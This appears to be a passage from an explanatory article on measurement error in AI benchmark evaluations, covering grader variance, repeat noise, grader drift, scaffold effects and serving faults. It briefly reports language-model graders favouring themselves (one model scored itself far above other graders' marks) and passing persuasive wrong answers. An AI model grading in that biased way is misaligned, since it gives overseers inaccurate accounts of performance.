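Once the pilot has produced the variances, a **design study** uses them to predict the error of evaluations that nobody has run yet. The simplest version adapts the variance formula from the first section to N items and M graders:

SE² = σ²(item) ÷ N + σ²(grader) ÷ M

where SE is the standard error of the score. Suppose scores on single items have a standard deviation of 0.45 and graders' averages have one of 0.03.

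| Items | Graders | Actual standard error | Standard error from items alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.027 | 0.020 |

Evaluators usually report the figure in the last column. With 500 items and one grader, it understates the error by almost half. Adding two graders reduces the error more than adding 4,500 items does.

Messing's formula has more terms. Leaving out temperature and some smaller interactions, the variance of the score is

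item ÷ N + prompt ÷ V + grader ÷ M + item-by-prompt ÷ NV + item-by-grader ÷ NM + prompt-by-grader ÷ VM + repeat noise ÷ NVMR

where each name stands for that source's variance, V is the number of prompts and R is the number of times each grader repeats each mark. Asking the same grader again raises only R. It therefore shrinks only the last term, which is usually small already because N, V and M divide it too. Adding a grader shrinks every term that contains M.

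### Graders as a sample or as a fixed choice

The grader term belongs in the formula only if the claim extends beyond the graders that produced the score. If a laboratory reports the pass rate that one named grader gives with one published prompt, the grader is part of the target quantity, and the standard error in the example is 0.020. If the laboratory instead claims that any competent grader would find about the same pass rate, the graders it used are a sample. The choice of grader then adds error just as the choice of items does, and the standard error is 0.036.

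An evaluator might also care about the average score from a fixed panel, but use only some of its members. For this case, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive a grader term of

σ²(grader) ÷ K × (P − K) ÷ (P − 1)

where P is the size of the panel and K is the number of graders used. With a panel of three and the numbers above, the standard error is 0.036 with one grader, 0.025 with two and 0.020 with all three. The grader term disappears once the whole panel takes part, because no choice of graders is left to chance.

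Messing's approach lies between these positions. He treats graders as fixed, because evaluators choose them deliberately, but his intervals still allow for differences between them. His nominal 95% intervals are too wide when the target is the score from the same panel of graders, and contain that score 99–100% of the time.

Evaluators who correct a grader with human labels of the tested model's outputs don't need the variance term for the grader, because the uncertainty of the correction replaces it.

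Some grader variance also cancels when the aim is to compare models. If the same grader marks both models, its general strictness drops out of the difference. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the variance that remains for a ranking as

model-by-item ÷ items + model-by-grader ÷ graders + remaining noise ÷ (items × graders)

Using more graders shrinks the model-by-grader term, which includes any self-preference.

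The questions can also be treated as either a fixed set or a sample. NIST's full report, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), calls accuracy on the fixed questions **benchmark accuracy** and accuracy on all similar questions **generalized accuracy**. Suppose a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right and always gets the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. Rerunning the test doesn't reduce that error. If a model instead has an even chance of answering each question correctly in every run, one run has a standard error of 5 points for either kind of accuracy, and ten runs reduce it to 1.6.

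Real benchmarks contain both patterns. The models that NIST describes averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Their performance on word problems about simple tables varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than their performance on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Repeated runs would therefore reduce measurement error more on the logic task, and extra questions would reduce it more on the table task.

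The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models, and NIST notes that some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. Keller and colleagues recommend a regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but relies on more assumptions.

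Published intervals often support a narrower claim than readers draw from them. Messing points out that the agent benchmarks MLE-bench and PaperBench report the spread between reruns of the same tasks. That spread does not measure how the agents' scores would change with other tasks or another grader.

### How much the grader contributes in practice

Messing applied his framework, **total evaluation error**, to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which funded his work. Four models answered 36 prompts, and three graders judged whether the 141 usable responses were safe. They judged 94% safe, so most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline cases.

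Differences between graders contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Graders' disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and their different reactions to prompt wording added 12.4%. These three sources made up about 73% of the variance, and their share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing removed any one grader. Differences between responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, while prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%.

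That last figure understates the importance of wording because it counts only the effect that a wording has on all graders alike. The 12.4% is also an effect of wording, and an evaluator with a single grader would be exposed to both. The shares also depend on the design. With more responses in the test, the variance between responses would shrink and the graders' share would grow.

The design study compared 360 ways to run the benchmark. Going from one grader and one prompt to three of each cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repeats cut it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the starting design. At the original budget, using more graders on fewer responses reduced the error by 9%.

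Prompt wording can matter much more in other tasks. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a preliminary draft by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), language models labeled business texts, and small changes in the setup moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Some of those changes altered the definition of the concept being labeled, and Messing's rule would exclude them because they alter the target quantity.

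Messing used Chatbot Arena to test how often confidence intervals contain the right value. Three graders, with five prompts each, judged 4,676 matches, each between two answers. He then simulated an evaluator who uses one grader and one prompt and computes the interval from the variance between matches alone. With 100 matches, the nominal 95% interval had reasonable coverage. With 2,000 matches, it contained the right value only 78% of the time. Intervals that also included the variance from graders and prompts contained it at least 95% of the time.

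The target in this test was the average over all fifteen combinations of grader and prompt, so the 78% measures how well one combination represents the whole set, not how often the interval would contain the verdict of human voters. In a separate check against the human vote, Messing found that averaging over graders and prompts raised agreement from 67.0% to 72.5% when graders scored each answer from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly.

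MMLU has an answer key and needs no grader. In Messing's MMLU data, differences between questions contributed about 80% of the variance and prompt wording 2.7%. Following the design study meant spending the budget on new questions first, then on new prompts once all 200 questions were in use. Asking each question three times instead produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. With large budgets, following the design study produced about half the error of never varying the prompt.

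The best way to spend an evaluation budget therefore depends on the benchmark. Adding questions helps on MMLU, but a team that did the same on AILuminate would waste most of its money. Messing's statistical model also leaves out the possibility that a grader is biased toward one of the tested models, so his AILuminate results describe the uncertainty of an average safety score better than the uncertainty of a ranking.

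### Sharing the work among several graders

Using three graders need not triple the cost of grading. If each marks a third of the 500 items, the grader term still falls to σ²(grader) ÷ 3, provided the graders differ only in general strictness. In CyclicJudge, a systematic version of this approach, the evaluator shuffles the questions and then assigns graders in a fixed rotation, so that each marks the same number of answers and their differences in strictness cancel.

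Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of grader choice with five models that served as both contestants and graders. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with answers scored from 1 to 10, and MindEval, which has 50 simulated therapy sessions scored from 1 to 5. On MT-Bench, with one answer per question and one grader, the choice of grader accounted for more than 94% of the variance of every model's score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the standard error was about 0.66 points with grader variance included and 0.12 without it. The grader's share of the variance is larger here than in Messing's results partly because it describes a score from a single grader.

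The choice of grader affected some models far more than others. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8.02 and tied for first place when it graded itself, but it scored 5.99 when Claude graded it, and the full panel ranked it last.

The table compares four designs that each use five grader calls per question on MT-Bench. "Answer" is the variance between a model's repeated answers to one question, "residual" is the remaining noise, and n is the number of questions. The last column shows how often each design ranked a different model first than the full data from all five graders did.

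| Design | Variance, apart from differences between questions | Different winner |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers, one grader for everything | grader + (answer + residual) ÷ 5n | 51% |
| Five answers, a random grader for each | (answer + grader + residual) ÷ 5n | 33% |
| One answer, marked by all five graders | (5 × answer + residual) ÷ 5n | 27% |
| Five answers, graders in rotation | (answer + residual) ÷ 5n | 20% |

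Rotation has the lowest variance because it cancels the differences in strictness and still collects five separate answers. The remaining 20% isn't alarming, because the panel's averages for the top three models were 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61, so many of the changed winners were probably swaps between models of nearly equal quality. On MindEval, a single grader changed the winner 20% of the time, and the other three designs never did.

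These budgets count only grader calls. If each answer is an hour-long agent run, five answers cost far more than one answer marked five times, and the third design may be better value. Rotating graders across questions, with one answer per question, avoids this problem and costs about the same as using one grader if the graders' prices are similar.

A grader's strictness doesn't carry over from one benchmark to another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so evaluators need a new pilot for each kind of task.

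### Bias that the graders share

Averaging scores across graders reduces the error from differences between them, but not any error they share. Suppose every grader passes some persuasive wrong answers, which adds 4 points to the score, and differences in strictness make scores vary between graders with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging three graders reduces the standard deviation to 3 ÷ √3 = 1.7 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.3 points, but the expected score is still 4 points too high in both cases.

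A pilot without human labels can't detect those 4 points, and neither can a regression on model graders alone. CyclicJudge defines its target as the panel's own average, so the target includes the shared error. Messing also limits his framework to reliability and says that deciding which grader is right requires outside labels. A pilot that compared only Fiedler's two graders, whose biases nearly matched, would have found little grader variance and missed the bias they had in common.

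Evaluators need both multiple graders and human labels. Averaging over more graders reduces the error that comes from picking an unusual one, but it helps less the more the graders' errors overlap. Human labels reduce the error of the average itself.

### Different verdicts from identical requests

The same grader can give different answers to the same prompt. Evaluators often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, to zero. The model should then always choose the most probable next word and return the same text. But providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. When two words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks.

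Zhu and Zhang (2026), in the preprint *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured how often a grader's answer changes when the same request is repeated. They had planned to study whether a model can judge unfinished solutions to arithmetic problems, and set stability requirements for their grader in advance. The grader did not meet those requirements, so they studied the failure instead. In one test, they sent 100 requests, each asking for a ranking of ten candidates, and sent exactly the same requests again at least a day later. Only 78 rankings were identical both times, although they had required 99.

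The day's delay explained little of the disagreement between rankings. In a follow-up, a typical pair of batches matched on 80.5% of rankings when both ran on the same day and on 80.0% when they ran on different days. A second round over five more days gave a same-day rate of 81.5% and a different-day rate of 81.0%. Four providers had typical same-day rates between 74% and 88%. Some providers return a "fingerprint" that identifies the system behind each response, but answers could differ even when the fingerprint stayed the same. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own hardware with software designed to give the same result at any batch size. Disagreement was 1.3% on a quiet server and 10.8% when the server handled other requests at the same time.

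These figures overstate the problem for ordinary grading. A ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairs, and one swapped pair makes the ranking count as different. In the original test, 98.6% of pairs kept their order and 95% of rankings kept the same winner. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks were close to a worst case. In an earlier part of the project, about 84% of the problems had four candidate solutions that were all correct or all wrong, which left no meaningful way to rank them.

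When many items are graded pass/fail, random errors largely cancel out. If 2% of 500 verdicts change between two runs, and changes in either direction are equally likely, the two scores typically differ by about 0.6 points. On AILuminate, Messing found that repeat noise was large for single responses but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. Repeat noise matters more when a decision rests on one verdict, such as whether a particular agent run crossed a safety line. The tested model's own answers may also vary more than the grader's verdicts, since a different word early on can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. Messing cites measurements at temperature zero in which the standard deviation of models' accuracy was as high as 9 points.

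When the exact ranking matters, an evaluator can combine several rankings into one. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, two combined rankings, each made from an independent set of five, agreed exactly 98% of the time. But repeats can't separate candidates that the grader scores the same, or remove a bias built into the request. An earlier version of the test asked the grader to answer A or B, and swapping which letter meant "correct" tended to reverse the ranking of the candidates. Repeating the request with the same letters would have kept that bias, but asking once with each assignment of letters and averaging the two results cancels most of it.

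Setting the temperature to zero also hides the grader's uncertainty. A grader that gives "pass" a probability of 55% will pass the output on nearly every run, just as it would at 99%. Stable verdicts at temperature zero are therefore weak evidence that the grader gives that verdict a high probability.

### Changes behind an unchanged model name

A provider can also replace or adjust the model it serves under a given name. This is worse than random errors because it can shift every verdict in the same direction. If a laboratory grades one model in January and its successor in June, a stricter grader in June could hide real progress. A dated version of the grader helps because it usually fixes the model's weights, but Zhu and Zhang note that the software around the weights can still change.

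Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, a preprint about monitoring AI products, proposes regularly re-grading a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, called anchors, with the current grader. The outputs and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's marks and the human labels must come from the grader. If the product's scores fall while the gap stays the same, the product has probably become worse.

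The difficult part is deciding when a shift is large enough to matter. A common approach is to test the gap for significance at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives. But each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and 20 independent tests would produce at least one about 64% of the time. In Li's data, this approach raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li uses a betting scheme instead. The scheme starts with a stake of 1 and, for each new anchor mark, places a small bet that the gap has moved in a particular direction. The stake grows when the gap moves in the predicted direction and shrinks when it doesn't. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the expected stake stays at 1, so the chance of the stake reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Li runs several of these schemes, covering each scoring criterion and each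 direction, and raises the threshold to allow for them.

A second set of bets tracks the product's own scores. If the anchors raise an alarm before the product scores do, or within a set number of items afterwards, Li attributes the change to the grader. Li allows this delay because a stricter grader also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product alarm first.

Li tested the method on two real changes to the grader. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader moved scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A switch to a stricter grading prompt was harder to attribute correctly, because it also set off the alarm on the product's scores. With a grace period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset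 of text summaries, the stricter prompt moved scores further, and the method was correct in all 240 runs.

Evaluators who test models months apart can apply the same idea more simply by keeping the old outputs and having the current grader mark them again alongside the new ones, so that the same grader scores both models. Anchors are cheaper, but they reveal only changes that affect the anchors' average score. For example, a grader that became more lenient towards a style of writing found only in newer models would still mark the old anchors as before.

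## Error from the scaffold around the tested model

A grader marks only the work that the tested model produces, which depends partly on the scaffold. If the scaffold discards a model's notes halfway through a task and the model fails as a result, even a perfect grader will record a failure. Neither human labels nor extra graders would reveal that the scaffold caused it.

### How a scaffold changes what a model achieves

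An agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of the work so far. The model replies with text. The scaffold parses it, runs any command it finds, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model submits its work or the scaffold stops it.

Between calls, the model keeps only what the scaffold sends back. On a long task, the record of earlier steps grows to more than the model can read at once, so the scaffold has to cut or summarise it, and the model may then have to rediscover what is missing. The choice of tools matters too, and more tools aren't always better. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent from the web company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when it had 2 tools instead of 15.

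A single line in the prompt can also determine whether correct work passes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs, and the benchmark's own tests grade each repair. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tells models not to modify the tests. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that a model without this instruction might rename a function and update the tests to match. This would be reasonable engineering, but the repair would then fail the original tests.

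A limit on tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) penalises models that work in small steps even more than the command limit in the farm task does. The scaffold resends the record on every call, so total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. A model that takes twice as many steps of the same size uses about four times as many tokens. Epoch AI sets its token limits high enough that models reach them only in abnormal runs, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

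A scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing too much of the task itself. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records page by page from a mock service that produces errors and duplicates. The original scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. In the preprint *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran seven models with this scaffold on five random versions of one task. All seven submitted identical files, which matched the true records perfectly. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and two scored zero.

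The second scaffold reveals more about the models, but it also requires them to write out the records themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models that scored zero, retrieved about 83% of the records when a scaffold wrote the final file for it, but submitted an empty file when it had to write out the records itself. Its zero is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles faults.

### Shifts in level, in ranking and in the tasks solved

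In simplified form, a model's underlying score on a task in a given scaffold is

model effect + task effect + scaffold effect + model-by-scaffold effect + task-by-scaffold effect

The scaffold effect raises or lowers every model's score equally. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50. A scaffold with clearer error messages might raise their scores to 70 and 60. Like a grader's general strictness, this **uniform shift** leaves the gap between the models unchanged but can move their scores across a threshold.

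The model-by-scaffold effect is a change in score that differs between models. If a new scaffold uses a tool format that model B was trained on extensively, model A might rise to 62 and model B to 66, putting B ahead where A had led before.

The task-by-scaffold effect changes which tasks a model solves, sometimes without changing the total. Model A might solve 60 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but only 45 of the same tasks in both. It then solves 75 tasks in at least one scaffold, and an evaluator who uses only one would miss 15 of them. Some of those 15 results would also change between two runs in the same scaffold, so an evaluator needs repeated runs to separate the scaffold's effect from chance.

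Real data suggest that this third effect is large. In the preprint *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models.

### Why the measured effects disagree

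Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In the workshop paper *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller differences. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
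|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% |

The pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. The largest gap is between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, where the 95% interval runs from an 18-point lead for OpenCode to exactly zero. With Qwen, the interval for the same two scaffolds runs from a 12-point lead for OpenCode to an 8-point lead for Goose.

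Those intervals are wide enough to contain an effect of 11 points, so the two results don't contradict each other. If a scaffold with a 50% pass rate is run once on each of 50 tasks, its score varies between reruns with a standard error of up to 7 points. With about 500 tasks, as in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is up to about 2 points. Epoch AI gives no intervals or run counts, but its figures of 11 and 15 points are gaps between the best and worst of three scaffolds. In a test of that size, chance alone would produce an average gap of at most about 4 points, so most of each gap is probably not due to chance.

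The studies also varied different things. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, the same written advice on how to work and the same 15-minute limit. Epoch AI counts prompts and sampling settings as part of the scaffold, so holding them constant removes some of the effect it measured.

How much the scaffolds resemble each other may matter even more. Vats and Golev compared three mature coding agents, whereas HAL compared a specialist coding scaffold, SWE-Agent, with a generalist one on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of the benchmark. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. Gaps of 34 points are too large to be due to chance, even with 50 tasks.

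Vats and Golev's average also hides differences between tasks. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK had the same overall pass rates, but OpenHands-SDK solved 69% of the tasks that required writing a new program, compared with 38% for OpenCode, and did worse at fixing bugs. These percentages each come from only 16 runs, so they are suggestive at best. For four of the six combinations in the table above, the paper's breakdown of failures also lists one or two fewer solved tasks than the pass rate implies.

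Its most striking result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with either model. Some of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include text that the provider had stored from earlier calls, while Goose reports a single total without a breakdown. With Qwen, Goose's total works out at only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few to include the prompt and history that an agent normally resends. The true difference in token use could be far smaller than 40-fold. Any real difference would still matter in a test with a token limit, because the scaffold that uses more tokens would reach the limit first and score lower.

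A smaller experiment on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, shows how easily chance can look like a scaffold effect. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the order of the models. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and finished last in another. But each model ran only once on 15 tasks in each scaffold, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. Random variation between runs could spread four such scores by about 0.2 even if the scaffolds were equivalent. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is about as large as the effect and present the result only as an estimate.

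These choices matter less when a model only has to answer questions. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

Hardy and colleagues measure how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models with a coefficient they call inter-scaffold reliability. In a long test it is approximately

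model variance ÷ (model variance + model-by-scaffold variance)

A value of 1 means there are no model-specific shifts, so the scaffolds rank the models identically apart from noise. Shifts that are the same for every model don't affect the value. The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The model-specific shifts have more than five times the variance of the lasting differences between models on Online-Mind2Web, and about a sixth of it on CORE-Bench Hard.

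Both estimates are imprecise, but their 95% intervals (0.00 to 0.58 and 0.63 to 0.95) don't overlap, so the benchmarks seem to differ. A low value can mean that the scaffolds are unusually different, or that the models are close in ability, since small differences between models are harder to reproduce across scaffolds. The value can also be high when a scaffold has a large effect on one model. Claude Opus 4.5's 36-point gain on CORE-Bench in Anthropic's own scaffold would have little influence on a coefficient calculated over 34 models.

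Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and many models ran in just one. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, had 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. The USACO data alone are therefore almost no help in judging whether the models would rank the same in a different scaffold. Online-Mind2Web has better coverage, with 10 of its 13 models run in both.

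The same data rank complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, very reliably, with reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks. When the target is the model itself, reliability ranges from 0.15 to 0.84. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise this model-level reliability by at most 0.10 on any benchmark, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

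Messing found a similar problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0, using 22,198 runs of 17 models in six scaffolds. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals also account for the choice of tasks and for model-specific shifts between scaffolds, which he estimates at a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and they separate none of the pairs.

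A standard deviation of 3.5 points would alone make most close comparisons uncertain. When two models run in the same scaffold, each has its own shift, so the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. A 95% interval for the gap would extend about 10 points in each direction before counting any other error. That is still narrow enough to distinguish models far apart on the leaderboard. This error matters only for claims about models across scaffolds, so a reader who only wants to know which model does best in the leaderboard's own scaffold can ignore it.

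Zhang, Xu and colleagues go further and argue that, on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often affects scores at least as much as the choice between comparable frontier models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, they report that six leading models span only 4.9 points in a common scaffold, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raises its score by 9.5 points. But models at the top of a leaderboard are close together almost by definition, and a wider selection would have spanned more. In Hardy and colleagues' combined analysis of nine benchmarks, the general differences between models were about equally likely to be larger or smaller than those between scaffolds. Which source of variation is larger depends heavily on the models and scaffolds compared.

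Researchers also disagree about whether more benchmarks would help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that they wouldn't, because each benchmark has its own undisclosed scaffold and the scaffolds' effects don't average out to zero. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The gain comes from averaging out advantages that a model has on only one benchmark. Averaging would not remove an advantage that a model has with the same scaffold on every benchmark, and one of HAL's scaffolds is used in eight of the nine.

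### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 places a model in small games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness on the same private games.

The two scaffolds differ in what they let the model remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

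Memory matters especially here because of the scoring rule. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level is

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human reference player scores 25% on the level, even if it completes it. Forgetting a rule and having to test it again is therefore expensive, and a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that the model solved 62.7% of the levels.

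Extra reasoning did not make up for the lost memory. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Because that run had so little reasoning to preserve, most of its benefit probably came from keeping the conversation. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

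Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar gap in July. It scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI then reported 38.3% using a scaffold that kept the reasoning and summarised older context (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's own post is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the company may have used a different baseline.

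| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (ARC Prize's run) |

Progress between the two models should be measured within a column. The gain is about 55 points in the first column and 62 in the second, although the second compares runs by different organisations and Astra had no room left to improve. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That 92-point gain includes 30 to 37 points from the change of scaffold.

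The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models in the same scaffold. The 99.9% score is a better estimate of what the model can achieve, and of what customers get when they use these features of OpenAI's service. It can't show that Astra beats a rival unless the rival also runs with its own provider's equivalent features. When OpenAI announced Astra, it used the 99.9% to say that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. That is accurate for the scaffold that produced this score, but in the Standard harness Astra is still 37 points below the ceiling.

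### Faults in model serving

Evaluators usually reach a model through a provider's servers, and a fault there can make the model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond and averaged four runs for each. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through the best providers and less than 40% through the worst.

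The causes were mundane. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers, or cut answers off earlier than advertised. One request route didn't pass on the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help this model.

The effect of failed requests on a score depends on how often they occur and how the pipeline counts them. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and 10% of requests fail at random, its score is 72% if failures count as wrong answers and 80% if the requests are repeated until they succeed. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted the question as wrong if they still failed, because it wanted to measure the providers. It normally resolves all errors before publishing benchmark scores,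 so the spread for GLM-4.6 overstates the error in a carefully run evaluation.

The choice of programming interface can change a model's score even when every request is answered. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both figures are companies' claims about their own products.

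Serving faults mostly lower scores, and they don't affect all models equally. Epoch AI found that providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and that providers tend to fix such bugs after a release. Independent evaluators want to test models as soon as they appear, which is when these faults are most common. Early scores may therefore understate a new open model's progress. Evaluators can check a provider by trying to reproduce a known score, or by comparing its results with those from the developer's own service.

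Sometimes tasks won't run because of a fault in the test environment, and evaluators leave them out. OpenAI used 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks to evaluate o3 and o4-mini, and Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out 16 tasks can raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if it solved all 484 and would have failed the other 16. Epoch AI expects the real effect to be much smaller, since models in other runs had solved 11 of the 16.

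### Underestimation from a weak scaffold

If an evaluation aims to measure the best performance anyone could get from a model, a weak scaffold biases the score downward. It can prevent the model from showing an ability it has, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. In February 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its SWE-bench Verified pipeline with a better scaffold, better environments and higher token limits. Scores rose significantly when it retested models, which means the old pipeline had understated what they could do. Because Epoch AI made all three changes at once, the results don't show how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

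Stopping rules can make a score underestimate a model's ability. An evaluator can put an upper bound on this error without a new scaffold by counting the runs that ended at a limit. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenHands-SDK reached its limit of 40 turns in 8 of 50 runs with Qwen and 9 of 50 with MiniMax. If all of those runs failed but would have succeeded with more turns, the limit lowered the scores by 16 and 18 percentage points, respectively. The actual effect is probably smaller, since an agent that is still working after 40 turns is often stuck.

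### A common scaffold or one tuned to each model

The argument for a common, minimal scaffold is that it gives every model the same help. ARC Prize originally tested all models with the same prompt and no custom scaffold, to measure the intelligence of the models rather than that of the engineers who build scaffolds. A test with Duke University supports this concern. With a hand-built scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the higher score mostly reflected what the engineers knew about the game.

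Tuning also favors developers who try more scaffolds. Suppose a developer tests its model in six scaffolds and reports the best score, while a rival model runs only in the common one. If model-specific shifts have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as Messing estimates for Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best of six scores will be about 4.4 points above the model's average, even if chance plays no part in the scores. Two equally good models would then appear about 4.4 points apart.

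But a common scaffold suits some models better than others. The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was about this problem. ARC Prize may have tested it through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If so, treating the models identically put OpenAI's at a disadvantage. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded with a middle position, under which evaluators may use general settings available to every customer but not scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He accepted that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, and asked testers to report the settings and the cost clearly.

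Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to measure the best they can do. It does both for SWE-bench Verified. Its standard scaffold is a simple loop with two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, so that neither company's models have to work only with an unfamiliar format. It publishes separate results from Claude Code and from Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

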